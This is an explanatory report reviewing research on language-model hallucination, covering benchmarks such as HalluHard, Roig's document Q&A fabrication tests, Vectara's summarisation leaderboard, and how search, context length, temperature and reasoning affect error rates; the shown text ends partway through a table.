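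The choice of sources probably explains much of the gap between the two models. Claude Opus cited many more encyclopedia articles, which are ordinary web pages that a model can read in full, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Opus's lower hallucination rate may therefore reflect easier sources more than better reading, and Opus might not be the better choice for someone who needs the findings of the original papers.

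Better access to documents should reduce these failures, as the researchers expect. But Leung and colleagues found that a model can also misread text in its context, so better access would not remove them all.

Search also makes the remaining errors harder to spot by looking up the references, which was never a very good test of an answer. On research questions, 37% of GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucinated claims had a faulty reference without search, compared with about 12% with it. For Opus, the proportion fell from 46% to 24%.

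### Errors that return in later turns

Hallucination rates in law, research and medicine rose as the conversation went on. The researchers attribute this to the model's earlier answers, whose mistakes stay in the context. The snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found within a single answer can thus continue from one answer to the next.

The researchers counted how many incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Among seven models answering research questions without web search, the share that reappeared ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 gave far fewer incorrect references in the first turn than DeepSeek-Reasoner (166 against 433) but repeated more of them (34 against 16).

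By these counts, repetition happens but can't account for most of the rise. Opus repeated only 10 of its 256 incorrect references, so nearly all of its later errors must have been new. An early mistake can still lead to new ones, for instance if it commits the model to a wrong account of a case. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. The instructions for writing them asked for specific questions about particular precedents or principles, and models tend to lack the knowledge to answer specific questions.

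In programming, hallucination rates fell in later turns, while they rose elsewhere. A conversation that began with a request to build something would narrow to fixing one function, which left less room for invented code. The hallucination rate therefore depends on what the user asks for next, not only on the length of the context.

### Easier questions

HalluHard's questions were meant to be difficult for strong models, so its rates should not be taken as typical. The same models do far better on easier factual prompts. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart of the company's own test results, lists a rate of 3.7% for GPT-5-thinking on FActScore, a test that asks for biographies and checks each claim in them. Its average rate on HalluHard, also without search, was 64.8%.

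With search, the easier test is close to solved. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows a rate of 1.0% for GPT-5-thinking on FActScore, and less than 1% on two sets of prompts about concepts and objects. An older model, o3, had a rate of 24.2% on FActScore without browsing, while no model in the chart exceeded 5.7% with it.

The contrast is partly due to scoring. FActScore measures factual accuracy, so a true claim passes even if the model can't name a source for it, while in HalluHard the same claim fails if its citation is wrong. The rest is due to subject matter, since basic facts about a well-known person appear on many pages that a model can find and read through search, while a detail from a specialist paper may appear only in that paper.

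Companies also have an interest in how such tests turn out. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* makes this point about a Google benchmark on which search tools also helped and Google's own model came first. The article credits Google with documenting its method and keeping some questions private, but still calls for independent replication. OpenAI's figures deserve the same caution, although they show an effect in the same direction as HalluHard's.

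The HalluHard researchers ran a smaller experiment to find out which kinds of questions lead models to hallucinate. They wrote 350 short questions, some about things that don't exist, such as the elevation of "Mount Everbriar", and some about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of a painting shown in a local gallery or who wrote a paper with fewer than 50 citations. The models abstained more often on the non-existent items and gave wrong answers more often on the obscure ones.

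The researchers suggest that an obscure item has left some traces in the training data, enough for a model to attempt a guess, while a made-up name has left none. If that is right, search should help most with facts that a model has only partly learned, because those are the ones on which it is least likely to abstain. The short format also seems to help. The models abstained considerably more often on these questions than in the main test, where the long, cited answers let a model keep writing despite a gap in its knowledge.

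HalluHard tested only models from August to December 2025. Hallucination rates fell with nearly every step up in size or generation within a model family, so newer models would probably hallucinate less. It is less certain that content failures would fall as fast as reference failures, because that depends partly on whether search tools let a model open the documents they find.

### The same test at different temperatures

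The researchers ran most models at temperature 0 and repeated the test for two of them at higher settings. They found that hallucination rates were largely stable. Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at T = 0 and 59.6% at T = 1. GLM-4.7-thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, averaged 77.1% at T = 0, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1.

Rates in individual subjects changed more, but in no consistent direction. At T = 0, Opus did slightly better in law (44.8% against 46.1%) and slightly worse in the other three subjects. GLM's legal rate was 67.7% at T = 0, 64.6% at 0.6 and 69.4% at 1. It was lowest at the middle setting, which looks like noise. With this many claims, the test could have missed an effect of one or two percentage points on the average, but probably not one of five or more.

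The two-answer arithmetic predicted these small changes in either direction for models whose leading answer is usually far more probable than the next. For Opus, search lowered the average hallucination rate by 29.8 points, while lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised it by 0.4.

Opus with search apparently also ran at temperature 0. If so, its hallucination rate was 30.2% with both remedies in place. GPT-5.2-thinking ran at its default temperature because OpenAI's models did not let the researchers set it. The repeated runs at higher temperatures were all done without search, so they show that temperature has little effect on what a model recalls from parametric memory, but not whether it matters more when the answer is in the context.

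## Temperature tests with the documents supplied

HalluHard left open how temperature affects hallucination when the answer is in the context. The largest test of this is JV Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (March 2026). Roig gave documents to 35 open-weight models and asked questions about them at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting. The models read and wrote about 172 billion tokens.

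Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a vendor of AI software for businesses, and another company, Signal65, provided six of the servers. Nobody has yet replicated the results with a different test. Roig also discloses that generative AI drafted most of the text and made the tables, which people then reviewed. Some of the prose doesn't match the tables, which are safer to rely on. For example, according to the prose, 17 of the 35 models invented answers to more than a quarter of the trap questions with the shortest documents, but the table lists 20.

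### Documents made from known facts

Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, set out a method that generates test documents from made-up facts, whereas most tests of this kind start with real documents and have people write questions about them. A program first fills a database with facts such as names, rents, dates and who works for whom. Templates, rather than a language model, then turn these facts into commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The same people appear throughout, so an agent who closed a lease may also have written a field report and received an evaluation.

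The questions come from the same database, so the correct answers are known in advance, and a program can score the models' answers without an AI judge like the one HalluHard needed. Because the facts are made up, a model can't have learned them in training.

Some questions need a single document ("What is the monthly rent?"). Others, such as how many leases a landlord has, require counting, adding up or comparing across several. The trap questions ask about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, or about a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause. The only correct response to these is "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent, and the program counts any specific answer as a fabrication.

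Questions also include format instructions, such as "Reply with only the number", which may make a model more likely to invent a number. The rates could therefore be different in ordinary chat.

The models received the whole collection in the context, with no search step. This rules out the errors in splitting, searching and ranking that accounted for three quarters of the failures in Leung and colleagues' system, so any remaining errors come from the model's own reading and writing. Roig used contexts of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens (32K, 128K and 200K). In the earlier study, the shortest of these held 110 documents and the longest 637.

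### How often the models invented an answer

At 32K, the best model, Z.ai's GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the trap questions. The published percentages fit a set of 126 trap questions, each asked eight times, so this would be 12 fabrications in 1,008 answers. The median fabrication rate was 25.8%, and the worst was 78.3%, from IBM's very small Granite 4.0 H Tiny. Only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%.

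These figures are better than a firm could expect in practice, because each is the lowest rate that a model reached at any temperature and on any of the three types of hardware, and a firm would not know the best setting in advance.

The rates also depend heavily on which questions a test includes. In Roig's earlier study, the model Qwen3 Next fabricated 40.9% of the time at 32K, but on only about 11 trap questions. In a follow-up with four sets of 150 trap questions, it averaged 19.9%, and in the 2026 study its lowest rate at 32K was 7.04%. Rates can vary even between large sets. A bigger Qwen3 model had rates from 11.2% to 18.5% on four sets of questions about the same documents. Comparing rates within a single test is therefore safer than treating any of them as a fixed property of a model. The temperature comparison is sound in this respect, because each model answered the same questions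 at every setting.

Roig tested only open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, and no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. The best current models may well do better than GLM 4.5 did, but these results can't show by how much.

### Extraction accuracy and fabrication

Many tests of document systems contain only questions that the documents answer. The table, which gives each model's best results at 32K, shows why such tests are not enough.

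| Model | Extraction accuracy | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 89.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% |

A firm that tested GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B only on answerable questions would find almost no difference between them. But if one in ten of its staff's questions had no answer in the documents, then at these rates Llama would give about five invented answers per hundred questions, and GLM 4.5 Air about one per three hundred.

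Models that extract facts well tend to fabricate less. Across the 35 models in the study's main results table, the correlation between extraction accuracy and fabrication rate is about −0.7, which is stronger than Roig's description of the two abilities as "weakly correlated" suggests. The relationship is still too loose to rely on when choosing a model, because fabrication rates ranged from 1.9% to 53.0% among the 21 models with an extraction accuracy above 88%.

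Larger models didn't consistently fabricate less either. Meta's Llama 3.1 fabricated 40.0% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 49.5% with 70 billion and 26.5% with 405 billion. Qwen3 Next, which uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for any one token, fabricated less often than all three. Roig suggests that the makers of the models with low rates trained them specifically to resist fabrication. That is plausible, since abstaining is a different skill from finding a fact, but the study didn't examine the models' training.

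### Longer contexts

Giving a model more documents usually made it fabricate more. The table gives the lowest fabrication rate that each model reached at each length. Models without a figure at 200K were not tested at that length.

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | – |
| Qwen3 Next | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
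| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | – |

The lowest rate for any model rose from 1.19% at a context length of 32K to 3.19% at 128K and 10.25% at 200K. This overstates the last increase, because GLM 4.5 can't take a 200K context and the lowest rate at that length came from Qwen3 Next, whose own rate rose by only about three percentage points between 32K and 200K.

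Fabrication also rose between 32K and 128K for 19 of the 26 models tested at both lengths, and between 128K and 200K for nine of the 11 tested at both. GLM 4.6 had been one of the better models, but at 200K, a length its maker says it supports, it invented an answer to more than two thirds of the trap questions. GLM 4.7 improved at 128K and then got much worse at 200K, so a good result at one length doesn't guarantee a good one at the next.

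Some of the increase may come from the questions rather than the length, because each collection has its own set of questions. A larger collection may also contain more near misses. With 60 leases in the context instead of ten, a model looking for a non-existent tenant has more similar names and rents to pick from. The study didn't separate these explanations.

This is a reason for a handbook assistant to retrieve passages rather than put the whole handbook in the prompt. Three short passages are a far smaller context than any Roig tested. However, the search may miss the passage with the answer, which turns an ordinary question into a trap question.

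### Whether zero was the best temperature

Roig compared the four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware and counted how often T = 0 gave the best result.

| Measure | T = 0 best | A higher temperature best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Questions across several documents | 51 | 39 |
| Extraction accuracy | 42 | 48 |
| Fabrication | 42 | 48 |

Roig concludes from the last row that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for the majority of models. The count doesn't support this, because a combination went into the right-hand column if any one of the three other settings did better than T = 0. If temperature made no difference, T = 0 would be best by chance about a quarter of the time, in 22 or 23 of the 90 combinations, but it was best in 42. By that standard the result favours T = 0 for fabrication, and the 54 wins for overall accuracy favour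 it more strongly.

A quarter is an imperfect standard, though. If each model's fabrication rate either rises or falls steadily with temperature, the best setting is always 0 or 1. T = 0 would then be best half the time if models split evenly between the two directions, and the observed 42 out of 90 is close to that as well. Eight runs at T = 0 are also almost copies of one another, so a lucky or unlucky answer doesn't average out as it does at higher settings. T = 0 is therefore more likely to rank either best or worst even when temperature has no real effect.

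The 90 combinations are not independent either. They come from 35 models, and many repeat a model on another machine or at another length, so they provide much less information than results from 90 separate models would. A fairer test would compare T = 0 with one higher setting chosen in advance and report the size of each difference.

Temperature usually made little difference. At 32K, the gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was typically about two percentage points, and at 200K it was mostly smaller. Roig later describes this as a two-point advantage for T = 0, but it is the gap between the best and worst settings, whichever they were. The gap was larger in some cases, reaching 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B at 32K, and 11.9 points for GLM 4.6 at 128K on questions that span several documents. The choice of model mattered far more, with over 70 points between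 the best and worst models.

For fabrication, the study's tables allow a more direct check on seven models. The middle column gives the rate at T = 0 and 32K on AMD's MI300X hardware. The right-hand column gives the lowest rate at any temperature on any hardware.

| Model | Fabrication at T = 0 | Lowest fabrication at any setting |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.4% | 3.4% |
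| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, compressed version | 24.3% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.6% | 26.5% |

Choosing the best temperature in hindsight would have lowered the fabrication rate by at most about two percentage points for these models, and two of them were already at their lowest rate. Part of the gain is luck, because the right-hand column shows the lowest of several noisy results. When Roig ran Qwen3 235B at T = 0 on two servers with the same hardware, the fabrication rates were 24.0% and 21.6%, a wider gap than most in the table.

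For DeepSeek V3.1, a low temperature seems to have helped a little. Its fabrication rate rose with temperature from 6.35% to 8.43% on Nvidia hardware at 32K, and from 7.71% at T = 0 to 9.79% at T = 1 on AMD hardware at 128K. But on AMD hardware at 32K, the rate was 14.38% at T = 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Roig suspects that an older version of the software that ran the model caused this higher rate. If that's right, a software update lowered the model's fabrication rate more than any temperature setting did.

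The small, mixed effects fit the worked example, in which a low temperature favours the answer that is already most probable, right or wrong. An invented answer can be very stable. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which apparently supplied no documents, 82% to 86% of repeated answers at temperatures up to 0.5 gave the same invented name.

Roig tested no temperatures between 0 and 0.4, so the study doesn't show how zero compares with settings such as 0.1 or 0.2, which many firms use. Based on the two-answer arithmetic, those settings would probably give much the same results as zero on short answers.

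### Endless repetition at T = 0

Models also sometimes start repeating themselves and never finish, and lowering the temperature toward greedy decoding makes this worse. Roig's program detected such repetition by counting the responses that reached the maximum length, so the count could include a few that were just very long.

| Model and context | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
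| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200K | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| GLM 4.6, 200K | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200K | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

The clearest temperature effect in the study was on the rate of endless responses. In eight of the ten cases that Roig lists, the rate fell at every step from T = 0 to T = 1, and in the other two it was also lower at T = 1 than at T = 0. With GLM 4.7 at 200K, endless responses were about 50 times as common at T = 0 as at T = 1.

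Once a model has written the same phrase several times, the most probable next token is often the one that continues the repetition. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and each repetition makes another more likely. At a higher temperature, the software will eventually draw a different token, which may end the repetition.

A rough calculation shows why T = 0.4 helps so little. Suppose that at T = 1 the token continuing the loop has a probability of 0.99 at every step, and there is one alternative. The chance of drawing the alternative at least once in 100 tokens is then 63%. At T = 0.4, the odds in favour of the loop rise from 99:1 to about 97,500:1, so the chance of leaving it within 100 tokens drops to about 0.1%, and at T = 0 it is zero.

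An endless response gives the user no usable answer, though it isn't a hallucination in itself. GLM 4.7 had a rate of 0.29% at T = 0 and 128K. Roig calculates that this rate would mean about 640 failed questions a month for a firm with 1,000 users who each ask ten questions a day.

Loops will be rare in most handbook assistants. At 32K, the rate was zero or close to it for most models. Roig's earlier study also found that loops came almost entirely from questions that require counting or listing things across many documents, and seldom from looking up one fact or abstaining on a trap question.

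A higher temperature can stop the repetition without making the answers right. When Roig raised the temperature for GLM 4.6 at 200K from 0.4 to 1 in that earlier study, the number of endless responses fell from 184 to 4, but overall accuracy also fell, from 37% to 27%. A wrong total could be worse for a user than an endless response because the failure is less obvious. Firms could instead shorten the context or use a repetition penalty, a setting that makes tokens less probable once they have appeared. Roig proposes testing the penalty but has not done so.

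### Smaller tests with the answer in the text

Several smaller experiments tested proprietary models. In *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, Windisch, Dennstädt and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the abstracts of 996 randomised clinical trials. The models had to return the number of people randomised, or "null" if the abstract didn't give it. The researchers tried nine temperatures from 0 to 2 and compared the answers with numbers established by two physicians.

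| Temperature | GPT-4o, within 1% of the true number | GPT-4o, usable format | GPT-4o mini, within 1% of the true number | GPT-4o mini, usable format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 99.1% |
| 1 | 93.7% | 98.8% | 92.9% | 99.1% |
| 1.5 | 93.4% | 98.7% | 92.8% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 89.2% | 92.9% | 90.2% |

The accuracy columns count only answers in a usable format. GPT-4o's accuracy at T = 0 and T = 1 differs by about four trials. At T = 2 the models often produced gibberish, sometimes after the correct number, as in "849 Duits.BOTTOM XTrella". GPT-4o's apparent improvement at T = 2 probably comes from excluding unusable answers. Windisch and colleagues suggest that the harder abstracts were more likely to end in gibberish and so be excluded.

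The results were similar in a second task, in which the two models sorted 900 abstracts by whether they reported a randomised trial and whether they concerned cancer. GPT-4o identified randomised trials with 95.7% accuracy at T = 0 and 96.0% at T = 1.

These tests show that temperature hardly matters when a model copies a number from a short text, at least up to 1.5. But the answers were only a few tokens long, so a badly sampled early token had little chance to affect later ones. The study also doesn't measure fabrication, because nearly every abstract contained the number or enough information to work it out.

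*Temperature-Induced Uncertainty in Fixed-Context Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an undergraduate project at Old Dominion University, tested longer answers. It paired nine questions about machine learning with fixed passages from a textbook and asked each question 30 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1. The answers varied more as the temperature rose, especially on hard questions. Yet an AI judge gave the 1,350 answers an average of 0.996 out of 1 for correctness and 0.998 for being supported by the passage. Differently worded answers can all be right, so variation alone is a poor reason to expect errors. Nine questions are too few to learn much about rare failures, and the passages apparently contained what the model needed.

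Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, found some support for avoiding high temperatures. They tested four older models with 7 billion parameters on two sets of 400 medical questions, each with its supporting text, at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Software broke each answer, the supporting text and a reference answer into simple statements, such as that a drug treats a disease. It then scored how closely the answer's statements matched those from the other two, with 1 as a perfect match.

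Most scores moved by only 0.01 to 0.02, but Falcon-7B, the weakest of the four models, changed much more. On consumer health questions, the similarity of its answers to the reference answers fell from 0.604 at T = 0 to 0.466 at T = 1.

The differences are small but follow a pattern. Similarity to the supplied text was lowest at T = 1 in all eight pairings of a model with a question set. It was highest at T = 0.3 in five pairings and at T = 0 in only one. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 0.736 at T = 0, 0.759 at 0.3 and 0.722 at 1 on the consumer questions. For these models, a lower temperature was slightly better than 1, but there was no sign that zero was better than 0.3. The score is only a rough guide to faithfulness, because an answer can closely resemble the supplied text and still get a crucial date wrong, while a correct answer can differ from the text because it is short.

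### Damaged passages

Retrieval often supplies the wrong passages, or only some of the right ones. Zhou and colleagues simulated this in *TempPerturb-Eval* with 600 questions based on Wikipedia, each of which required combining two to four sentences. They started with all the supporting sentences, then either replaced some with irrelevant ones from the same article, deleted some, or masked the names in some. Five models answered each version three times, at temperatures up to 2.

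The models handled the damage fairly well at low temperatures, but it did more harm at high ones. The GPT models' scores began to fall at T = 1.4, while the Llama models' scores fell more gently, starting at T = 0.6. At T = 2, GPT-4o's answers to questions with missing sentences often contained random words, bits of code and a mixture of languages. The scores of DeepSeek's reasoning model stayed almost flat across the whole range, which could mean that the model is robust or that its provider ignores the temperature setting, as some providers do for reasoning models.

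In work presented at a conference in May 2026, Zhou and colleagues conclude that temperature affects correctness more than the type of damage does. This conclusion depends on including temperatures up to 2, which few firms would use for a document assistant. The GPT models' scores were stable at temperatures from 0 to 1.

The scoring is a bigger problem for studying hallucination. Zhou and colleagues compared each answer with the correct one using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. After they removed a key sentence, a model should often have abstained. When asked whether Indiana University or Ohio State University has the third-largest campus in the United States, GPT-4o did abstain, replying that the retrieved document did not give the sizes. That reply loses points because it doesn't resemble the correct answer, while a fluent answer that names the wrong university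 can score well. The experiment shows that very high temperatures ruin answers, but not whether a low temperature makes a model more or less likely to invent the missing information.

### Rewriting a supplied document

In some tasks, the user's document is the only permitted source. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 25 made-up résumés to suit job advertisements. The advertisements asked for skills the candidates didn't have, which could lead the model to add them. A program checked the rewrites for certain kinds of invention, such as cloud services missing from the original, or technologies that didn't exist when the candidate held the job.

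| Temperature | Inventions per résumé, no safeguards | Inventions per résumé, all safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.72 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.24 |

Inventions were most common at T = 0 without safeguards and at T = 1 with safeguards, which included strict instructions and several automatic checks. The worked example suggests an explanation. Without instructions to leave the facts alone, the most probable rewrite may be one that borrows keywords from the advertisement, and greedy decoding chooses it every time. With strict instructions, the most probable rewrite stays close to the original, and inventions come from occasional unlikely draws. At T = 1, for instance, the model credited a bank analyst with using "vector databases for semantic search" in a job that ended in 2019, though it had respected the dates at T = 0.

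The numbers are too small to confirm this. The standard deviation of the count per résumé was larger than the average, and chance could easily have produced the fall from 2.48 to 1.72. With all safeguards on, the program found three inventions at T = 0 and six at T = 1. At least two of the three at T = 0 were probably false alarms over reworded job titles.

One of the safeguards also shares its code with the detector. It finds newly added cloud services and restores the original text before the detector checks for them, so the detector can never find any. Indukuri and Agrawal acknowledge this and call for an independent check. Because of this overlap, the right-hand column probably understates how much invented content remained.

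The instructions made a much larger difference than the temperature. At T = 0, adding only the instructions to preserve facts, names and the number of bullet points reduced the detected inventions from 62 to none, while changing the temperature never removed more than about a third. No automatic checks were in place that could have hidden inventions. However, the detector looks for a short list of problems and would miss an exaggerated sales figure, so the résumés may still have contained inventions.

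### How retrieval reduces sensitivity to temperature

If documents make one answer much more probable than the rest, temperature should matter less. Song, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Graph retrieval augmented large language models*. They asked three GPT models to name a patient's rare genetic disease from details such as age, mutation and facial features, with and without retrieval from a database they had built from 509 publications. Each model answered four sets of 100 questions, once at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1.

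Retrieval made accuracy vary less across the six temperatures, reducing its standard deviation by 54% on average. For GPT-4o on open questions about published cases, for example, the standard deviation was 2.26 percentage points without retrieval and 0.41 or 0.75 with it, depending on the retrieval method.

Higher accuracy alone explains some of this reduction. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's accuracy on those questions from about 69% to about 95%, which left fewer doubtful questions where temperature could change the answer. But accuracy can't explain all of it, because the variation also fell by 42% on a harder set of cases from another database, where GPT-4o with retrieval was right only 60% to 72% of the time.

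Song and colleagues had one answer per question at each temperature, so the variation they measured also includes random differences between runs. They therefore can't tell whether a model is less sensitive to temperature or just gives steadier answers. The practical result for a firm is similar, because the more the documents influence the model's answers, the less difference a low temperature makes.

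Song and colleagues note that the system remained stable even when the retrieved information contained errors, because it retrieved the same evidence each time it was given the same question.

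## Summarising an article that is in the prompt

Like Roig's test, summarising an article that is in the prompt involves no search, so any hallucination comes from the model's reading and writing. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software and hallucination detectors, has ranked models on this task since 2023. In November 2025 it switched to a harder test, with more than 7,700 articles and instructions that forbid outside knowledge. By Vectara's count, the best model when the new test launched, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, hallucinated in 3.3% of its summaries, and several of the most capable models of the time hallucinated in more than 10% of theirs.

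Hallucination here means a departure from the article, even if the added statement is true. The leaderboard therefore measures faithfulness, not factual accuracy.

### How Vectara scores a summary

The articles cover ten subjects, including law, medicine, finance and sport, and the longest are about 32,000 tokens. Vectara classes 3,792 articles as simple and 3,939 as complex. One simple article is a first-person account of living with panic attacks. A complex one comes from a chip manual and explains how the signals on 16 pins determine the way a device starts up, so a summary has to distinguish between several ranges of pin numbers.

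The model must use only the article and keep its summary to at most a fifth of the article's length. It is also told, "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." If the text is unreadable or has too little content, the model should reply with a fixed refusal sentence.

Vectara's detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then compares the summary with the article and scores it from 0 to 1, where 1 means full agreement. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Each summary gets one verdict regardless of length, which puts long summaries at a disadvantage. If every sentence had a 2% chance of containing an error, a perfect detector would flag about 10% of five-sentence summaries and 18% of ten-sentence ones. HalluHard mostly scored single claims, so its percentages aren't comparable with Vectara's.

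Refusals don't count as hallucinations. Vectara reports them through an answer rate, the share of articles that a model summarised, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those with a rate of at least 95%. That still leaves room for a flattering score. Suppose a model refused 5% of the articles and hallucinated on 3.3% of the rest. If it would have hallucinated on every article it refused, its rate without refusals would be about 8%. (This is the worst case, and some refusals may be correct.)

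According to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a profile of the project by the software agency DEV.co, Vectara keeps the articles private so that developers can't tune models to them. This also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. By May 2026 the leaderboard covered more than 100 models and used version 2.3 of HHEM.

### Results on short and long articles

The earlier test used about 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard* reproduces the project's documentation with the results as of August 2025, three months before the change.

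| Model | Short articles, August 2025 | New articles, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9% | above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.7% to 14.3% | above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% |

The ranges cover two reasoning settings of GPT-5 and two versions of R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also exceeded 10% on the new articles. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM ranked just behind Flash-Lite.

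With its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5 had half of Flash-Lite's hallucination rate on the short articles. On the new articles, GPT-5's rate was at least three times Flash-Lite's. Vectara had also rewritten the instructions and may have updated its detector, so the articles may not account for the whole change.

In the new test, Vectara found consistently higher hallucination rates for complex articles than for simple ones, and rates generally rose with article length. The scoring may explain some of the effect of length. A summary can be up to a fifth as long as the article, which allows 100 words for a 500-word article but 4,000 for a 20,000-word one, and a longer summary has more chances to fail. But Roig also found more fabrication with longer contexts, in a test where the answers stayed short.

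### The temperature setting

Vectara writes in the documentation for the older test that it called the models at a temperature of 0. The prompt also contained the whole source, so the test combined both remedies. Hallucination rates still ranged from 0.6% for Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B to 29.9% for the much older Falcon-7B.

The temperature of zero may not have applied to every model, since OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept a temperature setting. Vectara repeats the setting in its notes on a few models, such as Amazon's Nova models. It didn't state a temperature when it announced the November 2025 test.

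The August list shows that the choice of model matters a great deal even when the source is complete and, for most models at least, the temperature is zero. The list includes each model at only one temperature, so it can't show whether a higher setting would have made the summaries better or worse.

### Whether reasoning makes summaries less faithful

Most of the models that Vectara singled out for high hallucination rates in November 2025 were reasoning models. The steps they write out before answering might lead them to add their own inferences. Reasoning models might also write longer summaries, or the detector might count true additions as hallucinations.

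The older results allow a rough check on the first two ideas, because they include average summary lengths and several pairs of related models.

| Less reasoning | Rate | Words | More reasoning | Rate | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 4.9% | 84 | GPT-5, high effort | 1.4% | 96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 98 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 4.5% | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental | 1.3% | 60 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% | 73 |
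| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 78 | o1 | 2.4% | 73 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.9% | 88 | DeepSeek R1 | 14.3% | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.0% | 68 | QwQ 32B | 16.1% | 202 |

The GPT-5 and Claude rows compare one model with itself. More reasoning lowered GPT-5's rate by 3.5 percentage points and left Claude's almost unchanged. The large increases appear only where a developer had trained a separate reasoning model, which points to the training more than to the reasoning steps. (The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is about nine summaries in a thousand, which could easily be chance.)

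Length may explain part of QwQ's high rate, since its summaries were three times as long as Qwen2.5's. But length can't explain R1's high rate, because R1 wrote shorter summaries than V3. A later version of R1 averaged 139 words per summary and hallucinated about half as often as the first version.

Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* also tests the reasoning steps directly. Vectara put R1's reasoning about each article in V3's prompt and told V3 to use it for a concise summary. V3's hallucination rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. When Vectara instead added "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's prompt, the rate fell to 1.5%. R1's reasoning therefore didn't make V3 hallucinate more, although R1 may use its own reasoning differently. The experiment used the short articles, so it doesn't show whether reasoning does harm on the long and complex ones.

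Yuan and Zhang (2025) got less favourable results in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, which compared eight reasoning strategies and three reasoning models on eight datasets. Explicit reasoning strategies often brought a model's summaries closer to the reference summaries but could make them less faithful. Reasoning models showed the opposite tendency. Letting a reasoning model think for longer did not reliably improve its summaries and sometimes made them less faithful. The added inference is thus a plausible cause in some settings, but neither study supports it as a general explanation.

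### Additions that are true

Vectara's explanation for R1 is that the model was "overhelping", or adding facts that seemed relevant. One article consisted of little more than a note that a comedian and a rapper host a show called *Weekly Idol*. R1 described *Weekly Idol* as a South Korean television show, which is correct but not in the text. In other summaries, it called the film *Rio* "animated" and identified the disease in a set of case counts as COVID-19.

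To check this, Vectara chose 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged only one of the two models' summaries. Five people then labelled both summaries.

| Model | Hallucinated | Harmless addition | Other hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

Harmless additions account for almost all of the difference between the models. The numbers are not estimates of how often either model hallucinates, because Vectara picked articles on which its detector had rated the two models differently. The company concedes that this selection may have inflated R1's share of harmless additions.

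The choice of judge has a large effect for the same reason. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* scored the same summaries with HHEM and with a Google method that averages the verdicts of general-purpose language models.

| Judge | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
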